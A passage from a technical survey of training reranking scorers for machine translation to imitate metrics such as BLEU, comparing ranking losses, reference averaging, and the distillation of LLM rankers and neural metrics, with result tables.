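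The paper samples these pairs using the scorer's current energies, which is meant to favour candidates the scorer rates well. But the energies are first divided by a temperature of 1,000, and the reported averages are all within 0.04 of zero, so the draws must have been practically uniform.

DrNMT looks at the whole list at once. It rescales the ratings so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, and turns them into a target distribution with a softmax:

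$$\tilde m_i = \frac{m_i - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e^{\tilde m_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde m_j/T}}, \qquad \ell = -\sum_i t_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With $T = 0.5$, the value Lee and colleagues used, the example works out as follows:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric's rating | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0 |
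| Target weight | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The target preserves the order of the ratings and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not their absolute level. The rescaling also removes the list's range, so the best candidate always gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the worst. A list with ratings between 0.40 and 0.44 would have the same target weights as this one if its ratings were spaced in the same proportions. Every list therefore counts equally in training, including lists whose differences are mostly noise. If all the ratings are identical, the rescaling would divide by zero, so the list has to be left out.

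ListMLE discards the gaps too. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, treat a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best candidate from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The loss is the negative log probability that the scorer makes all these choices as the metric would. With the candidates numbered in the metric's order,

$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

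The ratings affect this formula only by determining how the candidates are numbered. Ratings of 0.90, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.05 would give the same loss as the example's ratings. There, C has to score higher than D even though their ratings differ by only 0.02, which for a single-sentence BLEU score could easily be an accident of wording.

To see how these differences play out, take a scorer whose raw outputs are 0.49, 0.20, −0.41, −0.49 and −2.20. The logistic function turns these into 0.62, 0.55, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10, so the scorer matches the metric. Then change it in three ways. The table gives the average regression loss over the five candidates, the average margin loss over the ten pairs, the softmax loss minus its lowest possible value, and the ListMLE loss:

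| Scorer | Regression | Margin | Softmax | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the metric | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 2.617 |
| Swaps the outputs for A and B | 0.004 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 2.763 |
| Every output lower by 1 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 2.617 |
| Every output doubled | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 1.731 |

Only the scorer that swaps A and B picks the wrong translation, yet its regression loss is small. The loss is about 25 times as large for the scorer with the uniform shift, which picks the right translation. If a scorer has limited capacity and data, regression could therefore train it mostly to fit differences that don't affect reranking.

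The shift does not affect the softmax loss, but the doubled outputs still get five times the loss of the swap, even though they give the correct order with more confidence. Xia and colleagues had criticised an earlier loss of this type for the same reason, that it can penalise a confident correct ranking more than a wrong one. ListMLE avoids this problem, because doubling the outputs raises the probability of the correct order from 7% to 18% and so lowers the loss. But the loss would keep falling however far the outputs spread, so training needs another way to limit the scores, such as early stopping.

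### Reference answers as candidates

The reference is the best candidate by definition, and adding it to the training list seems like free information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this by making the reference one member of the pair in a growing share of comparisons, with a scorer that reads only the translation:

| Share of pairs that include the reference | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
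| German–English BLEU | 35.68 | 35.00 | 34.20 | 33.75 |
| French–English BLEU | 33.77 | 33.15 | 31.65 | 30.82 |

Performance fell at every step. With the reference in every pair, reranking did slightly worse than ordinary decoding in both languages. The paper's explanation is that the generator almost never produces the exact reference, so a scorer that learns to recognise references learns little about how to rank the generator's own sentences. It may only have learned to tell human writing from machine writing. Noise-contrastive estimation, a related method that trains the scorer to make that distinction, scored 34.47 on German–English, compared with 35.68 for ranking the samples.

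The other systems were less strict about excluding the reference. BLEUR's training data include it, but its influence is probably small among up to 203 candidates. He and colleagues include one reference with every ten retrieved sentences, a much larger share. They remove it when choosing the checkpoint, so they test whether the scorer can find the retrieved sentence most like the references. This is the right test because the reference will also be missing when the scorer is used. Neither paper tried leaving the reference out of training.

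### How many candidates, and how varied

The number of candidates per input seems to matter little beyond a few dozen. BLEUR's reranking score rose by about 1 BLEU point as the number of random samples per source grew, and levelled off at around 64. Lee and colleagues trained DrNMT on lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidates. When reranking lists of 200, the scorer trained on 5 candidates gained 3.2 BLEU points over beam search, and the one trained on 50 gained 3.4. Longer training lists were slightly better even when the lists to be reranked were short, so training and reranking lists don't need to be the same length.

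More varied candidates help, up to a point. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retrained their generator with a small bonus for spreading its probability over more words, which made its samples more diverse. The oracle score rose from 67.54 to 68.21 and the reranked output's score from 37.58 to 37.88, while ordinary decoding gained only 0.09. A bonus ten times larger made the samples worse, and the oracle score fell to 65.76.

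Lee and colleagues also tried letting DrNMT compare candidates directly, by adding a layer that combines information from the whole list before DrNMT scores any candidate. BLEU was 27.6 with or without the layer, so scoring candidates one at a time did not lower BLEU in this test.

### Data and pretraining

A scorer gets one training signal per source sentence, from the whole list of candidates, while a generator trained on next-word prediction gets feedback on every word. DrNMT has hundreds of millions of parameters to fit with that one signal per sentence, so Lee and colleagues expected overfitting. Their ablations on German–English validation data show how much preventing it affects the score. For comparison, beam search scored 24.7.

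| Version of DrNMT | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full system | 27.6 |
| Source sentence hidden from the scorer | 27.4 |
| Raw BLEU scores in the target, without rescaling | 27.2 |
| First 6 of 12 layers only | 27.1 |
| No pretraining | 26.8 |
| First 3 layers only | 26.7 |
| No back-translated data | 25.6 |

Back-translation makes extra training pairs from text that exists only in the target language. A model translates each sentence into the source language, and the original sentence serves as the reference. Without these pairs, DrNMT lost 2 points, more than two-thirds of its gain over beam search. The loss was largely due to having less data, since the ablation removed 17 million sentences of extra English text, about 98% of the data, and left only 326,000 pairs of human translations. The scorer began to overfit after 15 passes over this small set, whereas it was at its best after 1.9 passes over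 the full set.

The extra pairs may also have helped because they were new to DrNMT's generator, which had trained only on the human translations. A generator usually translates sentences it trained on better than new ones, so its candidates for its own training data are not typical of those the scorer will receive in use. The candidates for the back-translated pairs should contain more realistic mistakes. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but a developer could easily do so by holding back part of the generator's training data for the scorer.

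Fifty candidates for each of 17 million sentences require about 850 million ratings, which is practical only with a cheap metric such as BLEU. A language-model judge could grade only a small fraction of them at a reasonable price, so a scorer trained to imitate one has much less data to learn from and a greater risk of overfitting.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that a scorer that reads only the English translation can learn from any language pair that translates into English, which helps languages with little data of their own. Training on Sinhala–English alone gave 8.62 BLEU. Adding German–English data raised this to 9.30, French–English to 9.76, and all the available pairs to 10.29. On German–English, which already had plenty of data, training on other pairs as well added only 0.07 BLEU.

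Pretraining improved DrNMT by 0.8 points, and a scorer that started from random parameters needed 1.6 times as many updates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gained a further 0.75 points by replacing one multilingual BERT with separate German and English models. DrNMT lost 0.9 points when it was cut to three layers, as the table shows, so with enough data the larger scorer was better despite the common worry about overfitting.

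The two papers' results seem to conflict on how much the source sentence helps the scorer. Hiding it lowered DrNMT's score by 0.2 points, while adding it raised the energy-based scorer's from 35.68 to 37.58. One likely reason is that DrNMT's final ranking combines the scorer's output with the generator's own probability, which already depends on the source. The candidates differ too. Beam search returns close variants of one translation, most of them faithful to the source if the best one is. Random samples vary more, and a scorer without the source cannot detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

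BLEUR's small gains are weak evidence against regression. Vassertail and Levy deliberately gave their scorer no pretrained language model, extra text or additional parameters, and they suggest that such extras account for much of the success of earlier rerankers. The DrNMT ablations support this. BLEUR also used a different loss, smaller datasets and only five candidates at test time, and Vassertail and Levy say they did not test relative losses under the same controls.

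### Order or full scores

The most direct comparison of losses comes from He and colleagues. They trained their scorer once with ListMLE and once with a divergence loss that uses the full scores, then had the generator write using the sentences each version picked. BLEU-4 here is ordinary BLEU, and SPICE is a metric that compares the concepts in two sentences and the relations between them. They trained the scorer on BLEU, so SPICE is the more independent check.

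| Scorer's training | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, only reference against the rest | 60.27 | 42.26 |
| Full scores | 62.40 | 42.39 |
| Order only | 64.19 | 43.37 |

Training the scorer on only the order of the candidates worked better than training it on their full scores, for both BLEU and SPICE. On SPICE, training on the full scores barely improved on a scorer that had never learned from the metric. He et al. suspect that the exact distribution of BLEU scores is too complex for the scorer to learn accurately, and they point out that picking the best sentence requires only the order.

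This result is encouraging for order-only training, but it comes from one task with retrieved candidates. The evidence is also indirect, because the metrics were measured on a generator's output rather than on the scorer's ranking. Changing the teacher metric moved the results by a similar amount. With ListMLE throughout, SPICE ranged from 42.64 with METEOR as the teacher to 43.37 with BLEU. Results with a full-score target also depend on how the scores are scaled. Lee and colleagues gained 0.4 BLEU from rescaling alone, so a better-scaled target might have closed some of the gap.

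### Maximising expected BLEU with the same scorer

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also replaced their ranking loss with an objective that looks more natural. The scorer's energies, combined with the generator's probabilities, define a distribution over translations, and training raises the average BLEU under that distribution. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient has the same form as in minimum risk training. On German–English:

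| Scorer | Ranking loss | Expected BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the translation only | 35.68 | 34.20 |
| Reads the source and the translation | 37.58 | 34.77 |

The experiment compared two ways of training a scorer. All four cells were rerankers, with the generator's parameters frozen. The results therefore don't show that imitating a metric beats optimising it directly, or how either kind of scorer would compare with a generator retrained by reinforcement learning.

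Noise in the gradient also weakens the comparison of objectives. The gradient contains two averages over translations, and the training program estimated one from a single sample and the other from ten. With a fixed list of candidates, it could have computed both averages exactly over the list. Some of the 2.8-point deficit may therefore come from the sampling.

This objective probably also gives a weak signal when good candidates have similar ratings. In the five-candidate example, with a softmax over the scorer's outputs as the distribution, the expected rating is 0.517 for the scorer that matches the metric and 0.510 for the one that swaps A and B. The difference is small because A and B differ by only 0.07 and neither has most of the probability.

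### When a ranking loss recovers the right order

The ablations measure results on particular datasets. Statisticians have studied whether, with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible scorer, minimising the loss leads to the best possible ranking. If it does, the loss is *consistent* with the ranking goal.

If every candidate had one fixed rating, any of the four losses would do. The difficulty is that the scorer does not know the reference, so from its side the ratings are partly random. Suppose that translators render some source sentence in one style 60% of the time and in another style 40% of the time, and that two candidates score as follows:

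| | Common style (60%) | Other style (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Candidate B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Regression favours B, the better pick, because the prediction that minimises its loss is the average rating. ListMLE favours A because A wins more often, and the size of B's wins doesn't affect the loss. The margin loss also favours A. Its minimum is where A leads by $0.05\alpha$, because moving A up to that point reduces the loss in 60% of cases and raises it in only 40%. With only these two candidates, DrNMT's rescaling turns every win into a win by 1, so it favours A as well. In a longer list, the other candidates would make the scale more stable, and the softmax target could favour either.

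In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) define a ranking's loss as the sum of penalties for all the pairs it puts in the wrong order. Finding the ranking with the lowest expected penalty is NP-hard in general, so no loss that a computer can minimise efficiently is likely to be consistent in every case. To their surprise, they proved that convex pairwise losses, the usual choice because gradient descent can find their minimum, fail even in easy cases with little noise, where preferences reinforce each other. In these cases, if people prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, their preference for 1 over 3 must be at least as strong as the other two combined.

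One of their counterexamples has three items. Item 1 beats item 2 in 25% of the data, item 2 beats item 3 in 1%, item 1 beats item 3 in 50%, and item 3 beats item 1 in the remaining 24%. The best order is 1, 2, 3. The standard logistic loss adds $\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ whenever $i$ beats $j$, but the scores that minimise it are about 0, −3.3 and −0.8, which puts item 3 above item 2. Item 2 never beats item 1, so training pushes its score far down, while item 3 sometimes beats item 1, so its score stays closer to item 1's. The comparisons between items 2 and 3 are too rare to correct this. The wrong order is only slightly worse here, misplacing 25% of comparisons instead of 24%.

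Requiring a margin that grows with the strength of the preference does not help. Duchi and colleagues proved that such losses are inconsistent too, and energy-based reranking uses a loss of exactly this form. They did find a pairwise loss that works when noise is low:

$$\ell = \sum_{i \text{ beats } j} a_{ij}\,(s_j - s_i) + \nu \sum_i r(s_i)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the preference and $r$ is a penalty, such as the square, that keeps the scores from growing without limit. Because the loss is linear in the score differences, opposite preferences cancel in proportion to their strength. In the two-style example, the net preference for A over B is $0.6 \times 0.05 - 0.4 \times 0.40 = -0.13$, so B comes first. When preference strengths are differences between item ratings, as they are with a metric, the low-noise condition always holds. In the paper's experiment on 100,000 film ratings,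 training with this loss gave a lower average test loss than training with either of two standard convex losses at every training size, but the improvement was small, for example 0.461 against 0.474.

*Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* argues that this negative result depends on the noise assumption, and objects that pairwise methods work well in practice. Xia and colleagues had already proved ListMLE consistent under an assumption of their own, but for the goal of maximising the probability that the entire order is exactly right. Reranking needs only the top candidate, and the two-style example shows that these goals can conflict. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found several popular listwise losses inconsistent with NDCG, a standard search-engine measure that gives more credit to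 the top of the list, and showed how to modify these losses.

A later journal paper, *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012), proposed combining all the preferences for a query before fitting anything. For a metric scorer, this would mean averaging each candidate's rating over several references and using the averages as training labels. In the two-style example, the labels would be 0.38 for A and 0.51 for B, and all four losses would choose B. But most translation data has only one reference per sentence, so the scorer has to do this averaging itself, across similar sentences.

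*Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) proves that, for ranking the labels that apply to an item, losses on single items succeed where pairwise ones fail. The pairwise losses apply a curved function to differences between probabilities, which distorts how the differences add up. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) shows that, to be consistent with the count of misordered pairs, a convex method needs a number of learned functions that grows with the square of the list length, whereas a scorer supplies one number per candidate. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex loss on the scores is consistent with average precision or expected reciprocal rank, two other search-engine measures.

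*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) shows that whenever any convex loss is consistent with a ranking goal, so is plain regression on a suitable value for each item. In reranking, the goal is to maximise the metric's rating of the top candidate, so the value to predict is each candidate's rating. The only advantage a more elaborate convex loss can have is therefore faster learning from limited data.

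Theory and experiment therefore support different methods. Regression on the metric's rating is the only one of the four methods that is sure to find the best candidate with unlimited data. With real data, He and colleagues got better results from order alone. The table of losses above suggests a reason, which is that regression makes the scorer predict a lot that reranking never uses. None of the four papers compared regression with a ranking loss on the same scorer and the same data. A developer could reasonably try a compromise, such as subtracting each list's average rating from its candidates' ratings before regression. This removes the effect of the sentence's difficulty, keeps the size of the gaps between candidates and still ranks them by their average rating.

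### Learning rankings from large language models

Search engineers face a similar problem. A large language model can rank passages by relevance to a query very well, but it takes seconds per query, so they train a small model to imitate its rankings. Because the large model returns only an ordered list, this is a natural test of learning from order alone.

In *A Systematic Investigation of Distilling Large Language Models into Cross-Encoders*, Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) used RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to sort 100 passages for each training query. They then trained students with 110 and 330 million parameters on the sorted lists. They compared two losses and two sources of candidates. The first loss, RankNet, applies the logistic loss to every pair of passages. The second, a new listwise loss, compares each passage's approximate rank with its true rank and gives more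 weight to the top ranks. The candidates came from either BM25, which matches words, or ColBERTv2, a stronger neural search model.

The listwise loss scored 0.002 lower than RankNet when the student trained only on these rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the source of candidates made a far larger difference:

| Passages to rerank, and test year | Trained on BM25 candidates | Trained on ColBERTv2 candidates |
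|---|---|---|
| From BM25, 2019 | 0.644 | 0.709 |
| From BM25, 2020 | 0.622 | 0.704 |
| From ColBERTv2, 2019 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| From ColBERTv2, 2020 | 0.654 | 0.754 |

The average gain is 0.087, about forty times the difference between the losses. ColBERTv2 returns passages that all look relevant, so the student has to learn fine distinctions, while BM25 lists contain more passages that are easy to reject. Training on ColBERTv2's candidates was better even when the student later reranked BM25's, so the benefit comes more from the difficulty of the training lists than from their similarity to the lists the student reranks in use.

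The better student performed about as well as its teacher, RankZephyr. After training first on human relevance labels and then on RankZephyr's rankings, the 110-million-parameter model scored 0.768 and 0.770 on ColBERTv2's passages for the two years, against 0.749 and 0.798 for RankZephyr. The differences were not statistically significant. On fourteen collections, most of them from other fields, the 330-million-parameter model averaged 0.434 and RankZephyr 0.437. The only training data from RankZephyr was its orderings, so its scores were evidently unnecessary.

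In theory, the logistic pairwise loss can go wrong when preferences are noisy, but a teacher that always ranks the same passages the same way gives consistent labels. A scorer that has to guess the reference doesn't have this advantage. The teacher's size also matters. *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning* compares imitating another ranker with learning directly from relevance labels. Imitation was generally better when the teacher was larger than the student, but not when they were the same size, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. This finding applies mainly to judges and other learned metrics, because BLEU's advantage as a teacher is its access to the reference. If human ratings are available, there is probably little point in imitating a judge no larger than the scorer.

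## What the scorer inherits and what it loses

BLEU compares each candidate with a reference that the scorer doesn't have, so even a perfectly trained scorer cannot reproduce BLEU's ratings. At best, it can learn a candidate's average rating over the references that a translator might have written. Averaging removes some of the error caused by the choice of reference, but the scorer still inherits BLEU's consistent mistakes.

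### The average over references

Suppose a source sentence $x$ has several plausible references $y^*$, each with some probability. The metric gives candidate $y$ the rating $M(y, y^*)$, which depends on the reference, while the scorer has to give a single number $s$. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $M(y, y^*)$ over the references. The expected squared error then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - M)^2\big] = (s - \bar m)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(M - \bar m)^2\big]$$

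The cross term vanishes because $M - \bar m$ averages to zero. The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so training can't remove it, and the scorer error is smallest at $s = \bar m$.

For example, take two equally likely references and two candidates:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Oracle's choice | A, 0.80 | B, 0.55 | 0.675 |

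The scorer prefers B and gets 0.55. The oracle gets 0.675 because it picks A whenever the translator happened to write reference 1. No scorer can close this gap of 0.125 without the reference. In general, if the scorer picks $\hat y$, the oracle's lead is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y M\big] - \bar m(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y M\big] - \max_y \bar m(y)}_{\text{needs the reference}} + \underbrace{\max_y \bar m(y) - \bar m(\hat y)}_{\text{a better scorer could gain this}}$$

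The oracle's picks aren't necessarily better translations. It picks A and B half the time each, so its picks would average 0.525 against a second, independently written reference, below the scorer's 0.55.

The part of the oracle's gain that a scorer can't reach grows with the number of candidates. If 100 equally good candidates had BLEU scores that varied only with the choice of reference, independently and with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 25 points above the average. With five candidates, the best would score about 12 points above it. Real candidates share much of their wording, which makes the effect smaller, but an oracle that picks from many varied samples will still score far higher than any real system could.

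### Noise and bias

The same average $\bar m$ splits the metric error into two parts:

$$M - Q = \underbrace{(M - \bar m)}_{\text{luck of the reference}} + \underbrace{(\bar m - Q)}_{\text{bias}}$$

A perfect scorer has $S = \bar m$, so only the bias remains. In the committee example, suppose translators choose "publish" and "release" equally often:

| Output | Reference with "publish" | Reference with "release" | Average BLEU |
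|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will release its report on Friday | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| The committee will not publish its report on Friday | 60 | 43 | 51 |
| The panel's report comes out on Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging corrects BLEU's ranking of the first two sentences. It doesn't help the third, a correct but loose translation that shares no three-word sequence with either reference. The sentence with the opposite meaning still ranks above it, and a scorer that learned BLEU perfectly would make the same mistake.

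The average also depends on what kind of references the training data contain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues examined 400 sentences from transcribed talks where their translation-only scorer had picked a better or worse translation than the generator. In about 30% of them, the scorer's pick changed a contraction, for example "they're" in place of "they are". The researchers suspect the scorer had learned to give higher scores to the spoken style of the talks. That might be a disadvantage when translating contracts.

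Some evidence suggests that imitation removes noise. In *COMETOID*, Gowda, Kocmi and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) trained reference-free students to imitate two metrics that need references, COMET-22 and ChrF (which counts matching character sequences). They then measured how often each metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as human raters. Some raters had given overall scores, and expert raters had marked individual errors.

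| Metric | Uses a reference | Overall scores, 13 language pairs | Marked errors, 3 language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | Yes | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| Student of ChrF | No | 0.832 | 0.777 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Student of COMET-22 | No | 0.848 | 0.788 |

ChrF's student beat its teacher on both sets of ratings, although neither was trained on human scores. Averaging is probably only part of the reason, because these comparisons are between whole systems, and much of the noise cancels out anyway over a test set of about 2,000 sentences. The students also started from a large pretrained language model, which represents words with similar meanings similarly, and this may have made it harder for ChrF's student to reproduce ChrF's reliance on spelling. That student was also trained on the tested systems' outputs, with ChrF's scores as labels. COMET-22 is less sensitive to exact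 wording, so its student had less noise to remove, and it did slightly better than its teacher on one set of ratings and clearly worse on the other.

He et al. found that an imitation can be a better teacher than the metric. They trained a fast search model to find useful sentences for their generator, using ratings either from BLEU or from the scorer that had learned from BLEU. The generator's output reached 58.54 BLEU-4 and 41.04 SPICE with BLEU as the teacher, and 62.50 and 42.42 with the scorer. They argue that the scorer's ratings are smoother and therefore easier for a weaker model to learn. Averaging over references would produce this smoothness, but so would the scorer's failure to fit the details.

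A language-model judge usually needs no reference, but its grades can vary from one run to the next. In *TQLite*, Jawade and Wolfe (2026) measured how often a judge ranks translations of the same sentence in the same order as human raters. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 54.0% with a single run and 56.3% with the average of three runs. Averaging one run each of o4-mini, o3 and o1 gave 57.1%. By the argument above, the predictions of a scorer trained on single grades should move towards the average of many runs, without extra grading. The scorer would still inherit any mistake that the judge makes every time.

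### Gains against the oracle

Published gains look small beside the oracle:

| System and task | Candidates | Ordinary decoding | Reranked | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based, German–English | 100 samples | 33.87 | 37.58 | 67.54 | 11% |
| Energy-based, Nepali–English | 100 samples | 6.07 | 9.82 | 11.91 | 64% |
| DrNMT, German–English | 50 from beam search | 27.7 | 31.5 | 37.4 | 39% |
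| DrNMT, Russian–English | 50 from beam search | 34.3 | 37.1 | 47.0 | 22% |

The gain is almost the same in the first three rows, between 3.7 and 3.8 BLEU, but the share of the gap closed ranges from 11% to 64%. That share therefore depends more on the candidates than on the scorer. When a good generator produces a hundred varied samples, the oracle has many chances to find one that matches the reference by luck. It has fewer chances with the Nepali generator, which is so weak that its samples seldom match, and with beam search, which returns near-copies of one translation.

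Lee and colleagues also caution that uncertainty in translation may make the oracle unattainable. A developer with two references per sentence could estimate how far out of reach it is by using one reference to choose candidates and the other to score them.

### How much comes from extra text and pretraining

A generator's gain of nearly 4 BLEU may not come entirely from the scorer's learned copy of BLEU, because the scorers behind such gains also had pretrained language models and, in DrNMT's case, extra text. Vassertail and Levy built BLEUR without these extras, so it serves as a control.

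| Language pair | Generator's own ranking | BLEUR | BLEUR and the generator's probability | Oracle over five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 28.23 | 28.51 | 28.69 | 32.93 |
| English–Arabic | 14.56 | 14.71 | 14.75 | 17.71 |
| English–Russian | 17.92 | 17.91 | 18.09 | 21.25 |
| Romanian–English | 33.48 | 33.96 | 34.06 | 37.50 |

The largest gain is 0.58 BLEU, and BLEUR on its own made no difference on English–Russian. The short candidate lists don't fully explain these small gains, because DrNMT gained 1.4 BLEU on German–English with only five candidates as well. Vassertail and Levy say they haven't proved that outside data and pretraining caused the earlier gains.

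One of Lee and colleagues' experiments helps to separate the causes by giving the generator the same back-translated text as the scorer. On the validation data, ordinary decoding rose from 24.7 to 31.6 BLEU, and DrNMT's gain over it fell by about half, from 2.9 to 1.5. The scorer kept its pretraining in this test, which had added 0.8 points with the weaker generator in the previous section's ablations.

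Noisy-channel decoding, the other comparison, reranks candidates without learning to imitate BLEU. It scores each candidate with a weighted sum of three log probabilities: the generator's for the translation, a language model's for the same text, and a reverse translation model's for the source given the translation. Developers tune only a few weights on validation data.

| | German–English | English–German | English–Tamil | Russian–English |
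|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.7 | 26.6 | 6.0 | 34.3 |
| With a language model | 29.2 | 28.5 | 6.2 | 35.8 |
| Noisy channel | 30.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 36.8 |
| DrNMT | 31.5 | 29.0 | 6.4 | 37.1 |
| DrNMT and noisy channel | 31.8 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 37.3 |

Most of DrNMT's gain is available without a learned copy of BLEU. Adding DrNMT to the noisy channel brought between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

Energy-based reranking gives somewhat better evidence that learning from BLEU helps. On German–English, ordinary decoding scored 33.87. Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised this to 34.42 by reranking with a BERT model trained only to predict missing words, and to 35.68 with their translation-only scorer, which was built on the same kind of BERT model but trained on BLEU's ranking. Pretraining alone therefore added about half a point, and training on the ranking added another 1.3.

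Across these comparisons, BLEU's ratings themselves contribute roughly 0.2 to 1.3 points, and the larger reported gains depend on extra text, pretrained models or both. A 4-point gain is therefore poor evidence of how well a scorer has learned its metric. The source of the gain may not matter to a developer who only wants better output, since a scorer is a convenient way to bring a pretrained model into a translation system.

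### Other metrics and human raters

If a scorer had learned only BLEU's quirks, its choices would be no better under another metric. Lee and colleagues checked for this with translation edit rate (TER), the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. A lower TER is better.

| German–English | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.7 | 58.0 |
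| DrNMT trained on BLEU | 31.5 | 54.1 |
| DrNMT trained on TER | 30.7 | 53.5 |

Each scorer did best on the metric it had learned, but most of the gain carried over to the other metric. Training on TER raised BLEU by 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for training on BLEU. Training on BLEU improved TER by 3.9 points, compared with 4.5 for training on TER. The remaining 0.6 to 0.8 points are specific to the metric. Testing on the other metric is only a partial check on quality, because both metrics compare words with the same reference and a scorer could exploit a weakness they share.

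He et al. tried training a scorer to imitate each of four metrics, including ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and METEOR. ROUGE-2 measures how many word pairs a text shares with the reference, and ROUGE-L measures the longest word sequence they share. METEOR also gives credit for matching stems and synonyms.

| Teacher | BLEU-4 | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.27 | 44.42 | 42.26 |
| BLEU | 64.19 | 46.01 | 43.37 |
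| METEOR | 63.00 | 45.15 | 42.64 |
| ROUGE-2 | 65.15 | 46.29 | 43.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 65.03 | 45.97 | 43.24 |

Training on any of the four metrics helped, but here training on a metric gave no advantage when the output was scored with that same metric. The scorer trained on ROUGE-2 led to a higher BLEU score than the one trained on BLEU, and training on METEOR helped least, even as measured by METEOR. One reason may be that the scorer in this task only chooses sentences for the generator to read, so the metric's peculiarities can affect the output only indirectly, through the generator.

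Human raters are the more independent check. Lee and colleagues showed raters 750 German–English sentences with translations from two systems and collected three ratings for each on a scale of 0 to 100. They counted average differences below 5 points as ties. DrNMT combined with the noisy channel beat beam search on 149 sentences and lost on 82. That split is very unlikely to be due to chance, so people noticed at least some of the 4.1-point BLEU gain, though more than two-thirds of the sentences were ties.

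The combined system won 123 comparisons against the noisy channel alone and lost 108. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The paper presents this result and the clear win over beam search as support for its BLEU gains. But this result is too close to show that people benefit from what DrNMT adds, and the win over beam search could be due entirely to the noisy channel.

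### Predicting a metric for another generator

Reranking results measure only the scorer's top choice. In *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model can predict the metric scores themselves. They translated 500,000 English sentences into German and trained a small network for each metric, using squared error and no reference. The predictions correlated at 0.60 with sentence-level BLEU and at 0.51 on average with the other metrics. Some of this correlation comes from predicting which sentences are hard to translate, which doesn't help in choosing between candidates for the same sentence. The best single feature reached 0.46 without a model processing the text.

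The network also learned patterns specific to the generator it was trained on. On translations from three similar systems, its correlation with BLEU was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than that of a network retrained for each system. On translations from T5, a general-purpose language model, the correlation fell to 0.20, compared with 0.73 after retraining. For a version that used only the text, it fell less, to 0.44. The full version also used the generator's confidence, and the same level of confidence can mean something different in another model. A developer who replaces the generator should therefore test the scorer again and probably retrain it.

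The metrics correlated weakly with human ratings, and the networks trained to imitate them lost most of that correlation. On a separate set of translations, sentence-level BLEU had a correlation of 0.11 with human ratings, and the network trained to predict BLEU had almost none (−0.03). TER had the strongest correlation of the metrics, at 0.35 ignoring the sign, and its network reached 0.13. The same network trained directly on 14,000 human-rated translations reached 0.20, and training on TER first raised this to 0.23.

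The model that Gowda and colleagues trained to imitate ChrF did much better than these networks. They used a large pretrained model and about 12 million training examples from many translation systems, and they tested the result on the easier task of comparing whole systems.

### Compressed neural metrics

When the metric is a neural network, the aim of imitation is usually to save compute. The scorer can then have the same inputs as the metric, including any reference, so it doesn't have to average over unknown references, and it mainly loses capacity.

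*FrugalScore* (Kamal Eddine, Shang and colleagues, 2021) trained small models to imitate BERTScore and the similar MoverScore. *Searching for COMETINHO* (Rei, Farinha and colleagues, 2022) did the same for COMET, the predecessor of COMET-22, using the combined scores of five COMET models as the teacher. *xCOMET-lite* (Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2024) compressed xCOMET-XXL, a 10.7-billion-parameter metric that also marks errors. In TQLite, Jawade and Wolfe used o1 and o3 as judges and trained versions of Gemma 3 to write the same lists of errors as the judges. A formula then computes the score from the list.

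| Student | Parameters, original and student | Agreement with people, original and student | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrugalScore | 35 times fewer | 96.8% kept | 24 times |
| Distilled COMET | 582 million, 119 million | 0.271, 0.258 | 2.1 times |
| xCOMET-lite | 10.7 billion, 278 million | 0.432, 0.388 | About 15 times |
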